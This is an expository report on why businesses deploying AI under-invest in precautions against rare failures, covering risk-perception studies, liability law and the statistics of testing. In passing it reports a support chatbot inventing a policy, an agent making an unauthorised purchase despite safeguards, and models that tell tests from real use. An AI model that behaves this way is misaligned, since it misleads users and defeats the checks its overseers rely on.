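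The results also fit the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how likely an event is by how easily examples come to mind. Communities that stayed dry but shared a television market with a flooded one increased their insurance by about a third as much as the flooded community did. They reacted no more strongly when the flooded county had a history of flooding similar to their own, although such a flood should have been better evidence of their own risk. Owners seem to have responded to the news without considering how much it applied to them.

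Hurricane Sandy, which struck New York in October 2012, had a more lasting effect on whether some owners held flood insurance. *Flood Risk and Insurance Take-up in the Flood Zone and Its Periphery* (Petkov and Ortega, 2024) compared homes inside the official flood zone with those up to 250 metres outside it. Inside the zone, the rise in insurance disappeared after three years. Owners who accepted federal aid had to keep insurance for about that long, so many had probably bought it to qualify. Just outside the zone, where far fewer owners had been insured, the rise lasted at least until the data ended in 2021.

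Petkov and Ortega conclude that these owners had learned from the flood. Many had thought they were safe because they were outside the mapped flood zone, but about a third of the buildings in that strip flooded. Unlike Gallagher's homeowners, who had decades of local records, they had good reason to make a lasting change to their estimates. Insurance was also cheaper outside the zone, which must have made it easier to renew. The lesson for deployers is that the first serious failure of a new kind can change behaviour for years if the precaution is affordable to maintain.

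Experiencing losses does not always persuade people to keep insuring against them. *How do households respond to social program reforms?* (Collier, Huber and colleagues, 2019) studied owners whose homes had produced at least four flood claims of more than $5,000 each within ten years. Before 2012 these owners paid at most 40% of the fair premium, which matches expected losses. Congress then decided to raise their premiums by 25% a year until they reached that level. In response, about a quarter of the owners dropped their cover within two years, while it still cost less than their expected losses. Many did so before the increases had begun.

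These people knew about floods, so neither small samples nor a failure to imagine the event can explain their decision. Collier and colleagues suggest that some may have compared the new price with the old one instead of with the risk. Others may have been short of cash, followed a simple rule about price or misunderstood the reform. A deployer could make the same comparison when a supplier raises the price of a testing service. If the price rises from $40,000 to $60,000, the finance department will dislike the increase even if the service is worth $100,000.

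### Managers near a hurricane

Companies might judge rare events better than households do, because they employ specialists, make large decisions in committees and face investors who can punish mistakes. Dessaint and Matray (2017), in *Do managers overreact to salient risks?*, tested whether managers also use the availability heuristic. They used 15 hurricanes between 1989 and 2008 that each caused more than $5 billion of damage, and financial data on 11,948 American companies. They compared companies just outside a disaster area, which had escaped by luck, with companies farther away. Hurricanes have shown no clear trend in frequency since 1850, and a strike nearby did not make another more likely in the next two years, so the managers had no new reason to worry.

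Managers near the disaster worried anyway, and their companies increased cash holdings by about 1.1 percentage points of total assets, or $15 million on average, compared with companies farther away. The increase peaked within a year and had disappeared after 21 months. At the peak, the companies' filings to the securities regulator were 62% more likely than usual to mention hurricane risk, and two years after the storm they were back to normal. Managers reacted to a first and a second near miss but not to a third.

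This is poor evidence that managers neglect hurricanes in ordinary times. Dessaint and Matray argue against that reading and conclude that the managers overreacted to a nearby storm and then calmed down. If the storm had alerted managers to a risk they had overlooked, they would have kept the extra cash, because the danger was still there. Investors would also have welcomed the correction, but they valued the additional cash at less than before. The study shows that managers' attention to a risk can change even if the risk stays the same.

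They also compare the $15 million with the expected loss. A hurricane cost an affected company about $14 million in market value, and the yearly chance of being hit was around 6%, so the expected loss was about $0.8 million. Managers set aside roughly the full loss, as if they were certain to be hit. This comparison overstates the mistake a little, because a company that holds more cash still owns it and gives up only what the money could have earned elsewhere, so the timing is better evidence of a mistake than the amount.

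Managers' concern about hurricanes fades faster than Bayesian learning would predict. Dessaint and Matray calculated that a Bayesian manager who started with a risk estimate of 6% and moderate uncertainty about it would raise the estimate to about 7.5% after one hurricane, then take 8.3 years without a hurricane to lose half of that increase. The real managers lost all of it in less than two years. Staff turnover does not explain the timing either, because the effect appears within the same company and under the same manager.

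The argument that managers did not neglect the risk earlier is not conclusive, because it assumes that managers who have noticed a risk cannot go back to ignoring it, and forgetful managers would do just that. Dessaint and Matray also found that companies in hurricane areas held no more cash than others unless the yearly chance of disaster exceeded roughly 10% to 15%. They note that this fits neglect, though it could also reflect the cost of adjusting reserves. Their study was not designed to determine what managers believe when no storm is in the news.

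Bankers react in a similar way. *Do Banks Overreact to Disaster Risk?* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined corporate loans made between 1987 and 2017. Banks charged unharmed companies near a disaster area interest margins about 6% higher than they charged companies farther away. The difference faded within a year. It was larger when the disaster got more news coverage and when the loan officer lived in the affected state, and smaller when many banks shared the loan.

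People may therefore judge risks more steadily when they decide together. Large companies also reacted less in the hurricane study, partly because they could borrow more easily and apparently also because they made more decisions in committees. This fits the evidence that large British businesses check their suppliers' security more often than small ones do. The owner of a small agency who chooses a chatbot alone is more likely to forget about a breach once the headlines stop.

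### Thresholds and short horizons

Howard Kunreuther, an economist who surveyed American homeowners in the 1970s, had a simpler explanation for why people go without insurance. In his account, people treat an event's probability as zero if it falls below some cut-off, and never think about the size of the loss. Dessaint and Matray report from these surveys that owners in areas prone to earthquakes and floods usually ignored the danger, but that after a disaster, uninsured owners were willing to pay ten times the normal price for insurance.

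Ignoring risks below a cut-off has different consequences from underestimating them. A manager who acts on a fifth of the true probability would still buy the $60,000 precaution if a breach would do more than $120 million of harm, but one who ignores every risk below 1% a year would not buy it however large the harm. The second manager might reconsider on hearing that 0.5% a year amounts to nearly 5% over ten years, although the risk is the same. A careful Bayesian would make the same decision with either figure, and would never estimate the risk at zero, however many years passed without a breach.

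Cut-offs can still be reasonable, because investigating a risk costs money. Suppose one in ten investigations of possible AI failures turns up a precaution that saves an agency $40,000 more than it costs. An investigation is then worth $4,000 on average, so if it costs $5,000, the agency is right not to start. But managers go wrong when they base the cut-off on probability alone, because it then excludes unlikely failures whose harm would be large enough to justify an investigation.

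The evidence for thresholds in companies is weak. Companies hold no extra cash where hurricanes are unlikely, which a threshold could explain, but so could several other things. Among homeowners, a threshold might explain why the uninsured ignore floods, but it cannot explain why people with four claims in ten years cancelled a subsidised policy.

Managers may also neglect a risk they understand well, because they expect to leave before it causes harm. A manager who stays for three years has a 98.5% chance of seeing no breach. Those odds alone do not justify skipping a precaution that the agency pays for each year, since each payment protects it for that year. Short tenures are a bigger problem when the cost comes first. Suppose a redesign costs $250,000 now and saves $100,000 a year in expected losses for ten years. The redesign is worthwhile for the agency, but a manager who leaves after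 two years will have the whole cost on record and only $200,000 of the benefit.

Bonuses can have the same effect even on yearly precautions. If a manager receives 1% of profits, the $60,000 precaution costs them $600 a year. Because the precaution reduces the chance of a breach by only 0.25 percentage points, the manager gains only if a breach would cost them personally more than $240,000. A 1% share of a $40 million loss would be enough, but companies can seldom take back more than the bonus. Fear of dismissal may or may not make up the difference.

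Short horizons do not explain the hurricane results well. A nearby storm does not make managers stay in their jobs longer, so those who cared only about the next two years should have kept ignoring the risk. Bayesian learning would not correct short horizons, because a manager can know the true probability and still leave the losses to a successor. If short horizons matter for AI, one would expect deployers to avoid expensive redesigns in particular and to spend more where bonuses depend on results several years later. Neither the flood studies nor the hurricane study tested this.

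### When the risk changes with the model

Hurricanes and floods were useful to researchers because the danger stayed much the same. The danger from an AI system can change when the provider replaces the model, which may happen within months, or when the deployer connects it to more data. A new model may be safer in some ways and more dangerous in others. Records from the old model are then a less reliable guide to the present one, so managers should give them less weight.

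If an agency halves the weight of its past experience every year because the model behind its chatbot changes, its record will never be worth more than two years of evidence, however long it has run the chatbot. Its estimate of the risk should jump after a breach and fall back fairly soon. This looks like forgetfulness in a homeowner but may be correct for the agency. The discount also applies to years without a breach, so a manager who dismisses last year's breach because it involved an old model cannot also cite ten quiet years as proof that the new one is safe.

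Reactions to other companies' accidents are also easier to defend. Managers learned nothing about next year's risk from a hurricane that missed their company by 35 miles. A breach at a rival that uses the same model may reveal a fault that both companies share. If the rival uses a different model with different access to customer records, the news may be as irrelevant as the nearby hurricane. Researchers could test whether deployers recognise this difference by comparing their responses to equally well-publicised failures in the model they use and in a different one.

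The sampling problem applies to AI with the fewest changes because it depends on arithmetic, not on the event's cause. It matters little for frequent small errors, which a deployer can count. But a deployer usually has not experienced a breach that has a 0.5% chance of happening each year, and frequent model changes make the little evidence that exists outdated sooner.

Ignoring risks below a threshold would do more harm in a company that uses AI widely. If a company has 40 separate systems, each with an independent 0.5% yearly chance of a $40 million loss, a manager who reviews them one at a time and ignores any risk below 1% will ignore all of them. Yet the company has an 18% chance of at least one such loss in a year, and an expected yearly loss of $8 million.

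How long a precaution lasts after a scare probably depends on what someone has to do to keep it. Flood insurance lapses unless the owner pays again, and extra cash lasts only until a manager finds another use for it. The agency likewise has to approve the $60,000 for outside testing every year, whereas a built-in restriction like Replit's stays until somebody removes it.

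## Who pays when a deployed AI system causes harm

A travel agency could judge its risks perfectly and still turn down a precaution that prevents more harm than it costs. In the earlier example, a $60,000 precaution cuts the yearly chance of a $40 million breach from 0.5% to 0.25%, which reduces expected harm by $100,000 a year. But if the agency would have to pay only $8 million after a breach, the precaution saves it 0.25% of $8 million, or $20,000 a year, so it will not spend the $60,000.

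The other $32 million is external harm, the loss that falls on other people and that the deployer does not have to compensate. Shavell's formula includes the whole harm, *L*, but the agency considers only *D*, its own loss from a breach. It will buy the precaution only if *D* is above the break-even point of $24 million, or 60% of the whole harm.

### How $40 million becomes $8 million

The agency's bill depends on how many victims make a claim, what they can prove, what the courts award, how much money the agency has and what it can recover from its model provider. The figures below are invented, but none of the assumptions is extreme.

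| Stage | Assumption | Amount left |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Customers and others lose money | $40 million |
| Claims | Victims claim for half of the harm | $20 million |
| Proof | Half of those claims succeed | $10 million |
| Damages | Courts award 80% of the successful victims' losses | $8 million |
| Contract | The model provider reimburses nothing | $8 million |
| Assets | The agency has $15 million | $8 million |

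No stage removes more than half of what is left, but together they remove 80% of the harm.

Many victims never make a claim because they don't know an AI system was involved. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) cites surveys in which more than 80% of American employers used AI tools in hiring, yet few applicants have sued. Experts suggest this is because many applicants don't know when an employer has used AI, and because lawsuits over new technology are complicated.

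Others know about their loss but find it too small to pursue. A customer who loses $50 to a chatbot's mistake will rarely go to court over it. A lawyer may be able to combine thousands of such claims into one case, but consumer contracts often forbid this.

### Negligence, strict liability and product liability

A victim who does sue needs a legal rule that makes someone else pay. Under negligence, the defendant pays if it owed the victim a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and so caused the harm. Under strict liability, it pays for the harm it caused even if it was careful. Product liability makes manufacturers and sellers pay for harm caused by a defective product, usually without the victim having to prove that they were careless.

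| Rule | Does it reach deployers? | Does it reach model providers? |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Yes, if they owed the victim a duty of care | Sometimes, though they are further from the victim |
| Strict liability | Rarely, because courts mostly reserve it for unusually dangerous activities such as blasting | Rarely |
| Product liability | Seldom, unless they sell the product or present it as their own | Uncertain in the United States, and wider in the EU from December 2026 |

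American product liability law developed around physical goods. American courts usually treat standalone software as a service, which keeps it outside these rules, though that may be starting to change (Haykel 2025, *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*). The rules apply more easily to software inside a physical product. In August 2025, a jury found Tesla partly liable for a fatal crash involving its Autopilot driver-assistance system.

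The agency's $20,000 saving assumes that it would owe the same $8 million for a breach whether or not it had bought the precaution, as under strict liability. A negligence rule can give it a stronger incentive. If a court would find the agency careless for skipping the $60,000 precaution and careful for buying it, the precaution removes the whole expected bill of 0.5% × $8 million, or $40,000. That is still less than the precaution costs, but the agency would buy it under negligence if a breach would cost the agency more than $12 million, compared with $24 million under strict liability.

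Victims also have to prove that the carelessness caused their loss, which can cancel this advantage. In most civil cases, they have to show that this is more likely than not. Testing would prevent only half of all breaches, so that figure alone gives a 50% chance that it would have stopped this one, which falls just short. To do better, they need evidence of how the attacker got in, and the agency holds most of it.

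Even when negligence law works perfectly, it also leaves victims to bear the losses that careful companies cause. An agency that has bought the precaution still has a 0.25% yearly chance of a $40 million breach, so its chatbot causes $100,000 a year in expected harm. The victims bear all of it, so the agency has no financial reason to ask whether the chatbot should have access to passports at all.

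AI agents may make proof harder still. In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) argue that the law is built for tools under a person's control and for people responsible for their own acts, and that an AI agent is neither. In their example, a user asks an agent for a report on market trends, and it sends out other agents that copy large amounts of copyrighted material. Nobody can sue the agents, and the user can deny having intended or foreseen the copying. This is a serious problem for systems that choose their own methods, but much less so for a chatbot that gives a customer the wrong answer.

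### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The best-known ruling against a deployer concerned a wrong answer from the chatbot on Air Canada's website. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. It replied that customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but another page on the site ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied for the reduction, but did not get it.

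In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, decided that the airline had been negligent because it owed Moffatt a duty of care as a customer and had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website. It also saw no reason why customers should have to check one page of the site against another.

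Air Canada had to pay C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and tribunal fees. The decision does not bind other courts. The airline gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked and no copy of the contract terms it relied on. A deployer that could show careful testing or a clear contract term might do better.

Moffatt's case was also unusually easy to prove. Moffatt had a screenshot of the answer, a known loss and the persistence to pursue the claim for 15 months. If a chatbot misleads 1,000 customers in the same way and only one of them proves a claim, the airline pays for about 0.1% of the harm. Moffatt's complaint had prompted at least a promise of a fix a year before the ruling, when an Air Canada representative said the airline had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot.

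### Mobley v. Workday

*Mobley v. Workday* involves far more people, and a victim's loss is much harder to trace. Derek Mobley and other applicants say that AI features in Workday's recruitment software rejected them because of their age, race, sex or disability. They have sued Workday, which supplies the software, rather than the employers who deployed it. They argue that Workday acted as the employers' agent, as *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (Law and the Workplace, 2025) explains.

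The case began in 2023, and the court has not yet decided whether Workday discriminated. In 2024 Judge Rita Lin refused to dismiss it, and in May 2025 she provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 or over to bring an age discrimination claim together. Claims Journal reports that in June 2026 she let most of the newer claims proceed, including one alleging that the software screened out people with disabilities through indirect signs such as gaps in their employment history. According to the timeline in Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, she refused in July to let Workday appeal early against a ruling on the age claim. That ruling allows applicants to argue that the software disadvantaged older people, whether or not anyone intended it to.

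On November 10, 2026, Workday asked the judge to break up the group of more than 15,000 people in the age claim and to refuse to certify wider classes that it said could include millions. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the filings, in which Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge" and says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of the people in the group. It also says applicants reported the same rejections and silence from 112 employers that had turned on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not. The judge will hear both requests on March 9, 2027. In *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, Mills (2026) expects that if Workday wins, the age claim will split into individual lawsuits, which few people could afford to bring.

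The judge may reject Workday's arguments, but they show how much a rejected applicant has to find out. Applicants do not normally learn which employers turned on the AI features, or whether the software scored their application. HR Dive reported that in 2025 Workday had to give a list of those employers to an independent administrator, but not to the applicants. According to Workday, the data that the applicants have obtained does not include applicants' ages. In June 2026 the judge also ruled that Workday could withhold its bias-testing data because lawyer-client privilege covered it. Privilege may encourage companies to test their systems, because they need not fear having to give opponents the results, but it leaves victims with less evidence.

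The employers can still be liable under discrimination law for using a biased tool, but so far the case has given them little reason to worry about the cost. If the applicants win, Workday will bear more of the loss, and it can change the software for thousands of employers at once.

### The law in December 2026

The EU is about to make it easier to claim compensation from software makers. Member states have until December 9, 2026 to put the EU's revised Product Liability Directive into national law, and the new rules cover products that reach the market after that date. The directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product. The maker of a defective component, which could be an AI model, can be liable along with the maker of the finished product. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence. They can also presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm,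 if technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove.

These rules mostly do not cover a deployer that only uses the software. A deployer can count as a manufacturer if it substantially modifies a product or presents it as its own, so the rules might cover a travel agency that put its own brand on a chatbot. Under the directive, people can claim only for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of private data, and not for a purely financial loss, discrimination or a breach of privacy alone. The directive would therefore not have helped Moffatt or Mobley, and it would probably have done little for the victims of the agency's passport breach, who would have to rely on data protection law or negligence.

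The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help people who sue over careless use of AI. It would have let courts presume, in some cases, that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's harmful output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it planned to withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. Claims against careless deployers still depend on the ordinary law of each member state.

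Some American states limit defendants' ability to blame AI for harm. Since October 1, 2026, Connecticut's SB 5 has barred employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims, according to Mills. California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars anyone who develops, modifies or uses AI from escaping liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Neither law helps victims discover that AI harmed them or prove how it did.

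California's AI safety law SB 53 mainly requires large AI developers to report risks and safeguards. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, point out that it caps penalties at $1 million even when an incident kills more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The maximum penalty is 0.1% of a $1 billion loss. They still think California was right to emphasise transparency, partly because insurers would struggle to turn greater liability into safer systems.

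### What model providers agree to cover

A deployer that has paid its victims might try to recover the money from its model provider, but their contract usually leaves the deployer with most of the loss.

According to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, Anthropic caps its liability to a business customer at the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. The terms also exclude consequential damages, which are knock-on losses such as lost profits and data. ConductAtlas reports that OpenAI's business agreement has a similar 12-month cap and that OpenAI accepts no liability for beta services.

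Suppose the travel agency pays its provider $200,000 a year and owes its customers $8 million after a breach. The cap would limit its recovery to $200,000, or 2.5% of what it owes. To recover even that, the agency would have to show that the provider broke the agreement, and the provider could argue that the contract excludes compensation paid to customers as a knock-on loss. Large customers may negotiate better terms, and some countries' laws restrict such limits.

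The main exception is intellectual property. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on November 13, include an indemnity, a promise to cover legal claims against customers who use its programming interface, if the claim is that their use of a model's output infringes someone's intellectual property. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms* contain a similar promise, which covers claims over a customer's authorised use, its outputs and the data that Anthropic used to train its models. Anthropic's liability limit does not apply to its indemnities, so this protection can be worth far more than a year's fees.

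If a travel guide's publisher sued the agency over pages its chatbot had reproduced, the provider might pay. It would not pay under this promise if the chatbot exposed passport records, invented a refund policy or treated customers differently because of their race. OpenAI's indemnity also excludes some copyright claims. ConductAtlas lists exclusions for customers who modified the output, turned off safety features, used third-party material or lacked the rights to their inputs. OpenAI also excludes some infringement that the customer knew or should have known about. An agency that edits the chatbot's text for a brochure may therefore lose its cover.

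Many AI providers began offering customers protection against copyright claims in 2023, while the main lawsuits over AI and copyright were still beginning. JD Supra's *Anthropic Joins the Party, Offers Copyright Shield to Enterprise AI Customers* reports that Anthropic joined Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and others near the end of that year. Business customers evidently cared enough about this largely untested risk that providers competed to cover it. This is evidence against the claim that deployers ignore such risks until harm occurs. Deployers had good reason to expect copyright claims, because publishers and film studios can recognise their own work and afford lawyers. Someone wrongly rejected for a job by an AI system is much less likely to sue.

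Customers also indemnify providers. According to ConductAtlas, OpenAI's customers cover third-party claims that arise from their use of its services or their breach of the agreement, including OpenAI's legal costs. Anthropic's customers cover claims tied to the data they input or to violations of its policies. If the agency's passengers sued the provider instead of the agency, the provider might be able to recover the cost from the agency.

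Terms for AI agents follow the same pattern. According to ConductAtlas, since September 30, 2026, users of OpenAI's personal agents, called Dots, have had to set limits for them and monitor them, and are liable for the transactions they make. These terms matter because safeguards can fail. In February 2025, an earlier OpenAI agent, Operator, spent $31.43 of a journalist's money on eggs without permission, according to Haykel, even though OpenAI had tried to prevent such purchases.

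By leaving the loss with the agency, these contracts give it more reason to take precautions than it would have if the provider reimbursed everything, so they do not explain why a deployer would neglect a latent risk. But they weaken the provider's incentive, which is a problem when only the provider can fix the fault. Victims who never signed the contracts keep their rights, so a passenger can still try to sue the provider directly.

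### Firms that cannot pay

A court can order the agency to pay $40 million, but it cannot collect more than the agency has. If *J* is the damages that the agency owes and *A* is its assets, its own loss is

*D* = min(*J*, *A*),

the smaller of the two amounts. A firm is judgment-proof when *A* is less than *J*, and the part it cannot pay does not deter it.

Suppose now that every victim sues and wins, so that the agency owes the full $40 million. The precaution still costs $60,000 a year.

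| Agency's assets | What it would pay | Yearly saving from the precaution | Does it buy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $40 million | $100,000 | yes |
| $30 million | $30 million | $75,000 | yes |
| $15 million | $15 million | $37,500 | no |
| $5 million | $5 million | $12,500 | no |

An agency with $15 million would skip the precaution even if the courts worked perfectly. Doubling the damages would not change its decision, because it could not pay even the original amount. This is one reason Shavell considers safety regulation a useful alternative to liability.

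The problem is worse for precautions that make a breach less harmful. Suppose the agency could limit the chatbot's access to customer records so that a breach would do $20 million of harm instead of $40 million. That would reduce expected harm by $100,000 a year. But an agency with $15 million would lose everything in either case, so the change would save it nothing.

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, reports strong evidence of this effect from studies of environmental damage. In one, the economist Judson Boomhower examined oil and gas producers in Texas after the state made it harder for them to escape clean-up costs through bankruptcy, and found that small producers' environmental records improved substantially. No comparable study of AI deployers seems to exist, but a small firm can now cheaply buy access to a powerful model and connect it to sensitive records,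 so it can cause a loss much larger than its assets.

Trout also describes an effect in the other direction. If a firm goes bankrupt and loses everything, its creditors would have received the money it spent on precaution, so the precaution costs the owners slightly less. This discount is tiny for rare harms. An agency that buys the $60,000 precaution has a 0.25% chance of going bankrupt from a breach that year, so the discount is worth about $150.

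Large deployers can usually pay what a court awards, except after a catastrophe. Air Canada could easily pay C$812, and a big bank could survive a $40 million claim. For them, the difficulty of bringing and proving claims probably matters more than inability to pay. Liability insurance could make more money available to people harmed by a small firm, but a firm that cannot pay a large judgment has little reason to insure against one unless the law requires it.

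### When reputation does the work of the courts

A deployer can lose customers over its mistakes even if nobody sues it. If this threat is strong enough, gaps in the law matter much less.

In April 2025 a bug kept logging out customers of Cursor, a company that sells an AI coding tool, if they used more than one device. When they complained, the company's support chatbot cited an official policy that didn't exist. Haykel reports that many customers cancelled their subscriptions. Cursor's chief executive quickly apologised, gave refunds and promised to label AI-generated replies. No court was involved, and the lost subscriptions probably worried the company more than a small legal claim would have.

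Trout, who works for a company that underwrites AI risks, reviews economic research that supports this argument when the people harmed are customers. If buyers can judge a product's safety, they will pay less for a dangerous one, so the seller has a reason to improve it even without liability. Some studies have found that stricter liability made little or no difference to product safety. Reputation can even lead companies to take too much care when they compete closely for the same customers.

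But reputation is less effective when customers cannot see how safe a product is. Customers who never learn that a chatbot understated their refunds will not leave because of it. Cursor's customers, by contrast, knew at once that something was wrong, and many were programmers who could compare their experiences. Research that Trout describes also finds that reputation can become less effective as competition increases.

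Even a visible breach would have to drive away many customers to justify the precaution. The travel agency will buy it only if a breach would cost more than $24 million in total, and it expects to pay $8 million in damages. Lost business would have to account for the other $16 million. If each customer is worth $400 in future profit, more than 40,000 would have to leave for good. A large agency might lose that many after a breach of passport records. It would lose fewer if customers thought its rivals were no safer, or if they forgot the breach as quickly as homeowners forget floods.

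Reputation does much less to protect people who aren't customers. A passport breach could expose relatives and colleagues whose details someone else entered when making a booking. They did not choose the agency and have no business to take elsewhere. Job applicants are in a similar position, because employers choose the recruitment software and applicants have to use it. An employer that wrongly rejects a good candidate also loses, but it usually hires someone else and never finds out.

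## What a deployer can learn about a model before relying on it

Even a travel agency that expected to pay for all the harm would need some idea of how likely a breach is. In the earlier example, a $60,000 precaution halves the yearly chance of a $40 million breach, so the agency should buy it only if the yearly chance without it is above 0.3%. No provider supplies that number, and the agency has few ways to estimate it before something goes wrong.

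### What a buyer sees

A buyer usually has benchmark scores, the provider's documentation, some security certificates and its own trial of the product to go on.

Benchmarks are standard sets of tasks for comparing what models can do. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, argues that a high score does not establish how often a model will fail for a particular user, because that depends on what the user asks. Two agencies could run the same chatbot and have different failure rates if one mostly gets questions about baggage and the other about disputed refunds. Zhao likens hard benchmarks to driving practice, where an instructor repeats difficult manoeuvres to expose weaknesses, whereas a driving examination is meant to determine whether someone is fit for the road.

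The number of known faults is no better a guide to how often software will fail. Zhao cites a study of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure roughly once in 5,000 years of use. Removing 100 of these would prevent 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent 0.2.

A deployer can also change a model's behaviour without much effect on its benchmark scores. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which researchers trained language models to sound warmer. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors, such as giving unsafe medical advice, but did about as well as before on benchmarks.

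Certificates mostly cover how a company protects its systems and data, not how a model behaves. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) examined 30 prominent AI agents and found that all but five had documented compliance with some standard, such as the security standards SOC 2 and ISO 27001. But 25 of the 30 disclosed no results from internal safety tests, and only three had documented testing by a third party. HubSpot, whose business agents run on OpenAI's models, had paid an outside firm to try to break into its product but published neither the method nor the results.

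A trial gives the best evidence of how a model performs with the agency's own customers and records. But trials are usually short, and Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so good behaviour in a trial may not last. The provider may also change the model afterwards. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) assessed 13 providers and found that all published a change log. Six had no published protocol for versioning and retiring models, which can make it hard for customers to know which version they are using.

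### Six hundred million clean trials

Suppose the agency runs *n* trials and sees no failures. If each trial has a probability *p* of failing, the chance of a completely clean run is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The usual 95% upper limit is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%, which for a large *n* is about

*p* = 3/*n*.

According to *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026), a company would need about 2,995 error-free results to show that an AI system's error rate was below 1 in 1,000. If the true rate were any higher, a run that long without errors would happen less than 5% of the time.

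An agency could run 3,000 test conversations, but detecting a rare breach takes far more. The table is based on a chatbot that handles a million interactions a year.

| What the agency wants to show | Failure rate per interaction | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|---|
| No more than 1,000 wrong answers a year | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| No more than 10 wrong answers a year | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |
| A yearly breach chance of 0.5% or less | 1 in 200 million | 600 million |
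| A yearly breach chance of 0.3% or less | 1 in 333 million | 1 billion |

The agency would need 600 years to handle 600 million real interactions. Simulating them at one cent each would cost $6 million, 100 times the price of the precaution. A more realistic test of 10,000 conversations would have a 1-in-20,000 chance of revealing a fault that causes one breach in 200 million interactions. Even if all 10,000 went well, the agency could not rule out 300 failures a year.

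This arithmetic also holds only if the trials are independent, they resemble real use and the tester recognises every failure. The example breach involves an attacker, and a random sample of ordinary customers might not include one. Before modern AI, Butler and Finelli at NASA concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that statistical methods would require an impractical amount of testing for life-critical software.

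### Looking where failures are likely

Most random trials test questions that never cause trouble. Suppose one customer message in 10,000 asks about somebody else's booking, and the chatbot can leak passport records only when answering such a message. The failure rate among these messages is then 1 in 20,000, so the agency could replace 600 million random trials with 60,000 targeted ones, which would cost $600 at a cent each.

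The saving is real only if the agency is right about which messages the model fails on and how common those messages are. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) gives some support for the first condition. It found that language models' failures follow systematic patterns, and used this to measure error rates between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 with far fewer tests than random sampling would take. Red teams, which hunt for failures, can show that a fault exists but not how often customers will trigger it.

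*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method that searches for rare events in stages. A program finds the most extreme answers in a first sample, generates prompts similar to those that produced them, keeps the most extreme of the new answers, and repeats. If each stage keeps one answer in ten, eight stages reach an event with a probability of 1 in 100 million. The method needs only the access that any customer has, and sometimes as few as 200 evaluations. But Eshra and colleagues tested it on excessively long and repetitive answers, and drew their prompts from an artificial distribution. The results can help a buyer compare models, but they don't estimate how often a model will fail in use.

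*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) presents a method that can estimate harm probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. The method alters the model's internal activity to make it less safe, then corrects for the change. Customers of a closed model cannot use this method because they cannot alter the model's internal activity.

Near misses are another source of evidence. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic asked models each dangerous question many times and measured how often they gave a harmful answer, even when they nearly always refused. The highest of these probabilities rose predictably as the number of questions grew. When the researchers used 900 questions to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true figure. That is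 impressive, but the agency's decision depends on whether the yearly chance is 0.5% or 0.2%, and a tenfold error could easily reverse it.

The agency can also look for near misses in its own logs, such as cases where the chatbot opened the wrong customer's file but did not display it. If there are 200 near misses for every breach, an agency that expects one breach every 200 years should expect about one near miss a year. It would still have to guess the ratio of near misses to breaches, unless it could learn from other companies' breaches. If 1,000 similar agencies pooled their records, they would expect five breaches a year in total.

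All these methods work better for dangers that somebody has already thought of. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) addresses dangers nobody has thought of by adapting a method that biologists use to estimate how many animals belong to species they have not seen yet. In its simplest form, if 10,000 trials reveal six kinds of failure that each occur only once, the chance that the next trial will reveal a new kind is about 6 in 10,000. With a million interactions a year, roughly 600 would involve a kind of failure that testing had missed. The paper's version lets developers check the estimate after every trial and stop testing once it is low enough. It is still subject to the 3/*n* limit, so it is more useful for deciding when to launch a coding assistant than for ruling out a one-in-200-million breach.

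### The market for lemons

If buyers cannot tell which models are safer, providers may have little reason to improve safety. The economist George Akerlof described this problem in 1970 using second-hand cars, some good and some "lemons". As *A Market for Lemons?* (2024) explains, buyers who cannot judge quality pay the same price for both. Sellers of good cars then get less than their cars are worth and may leave the market.

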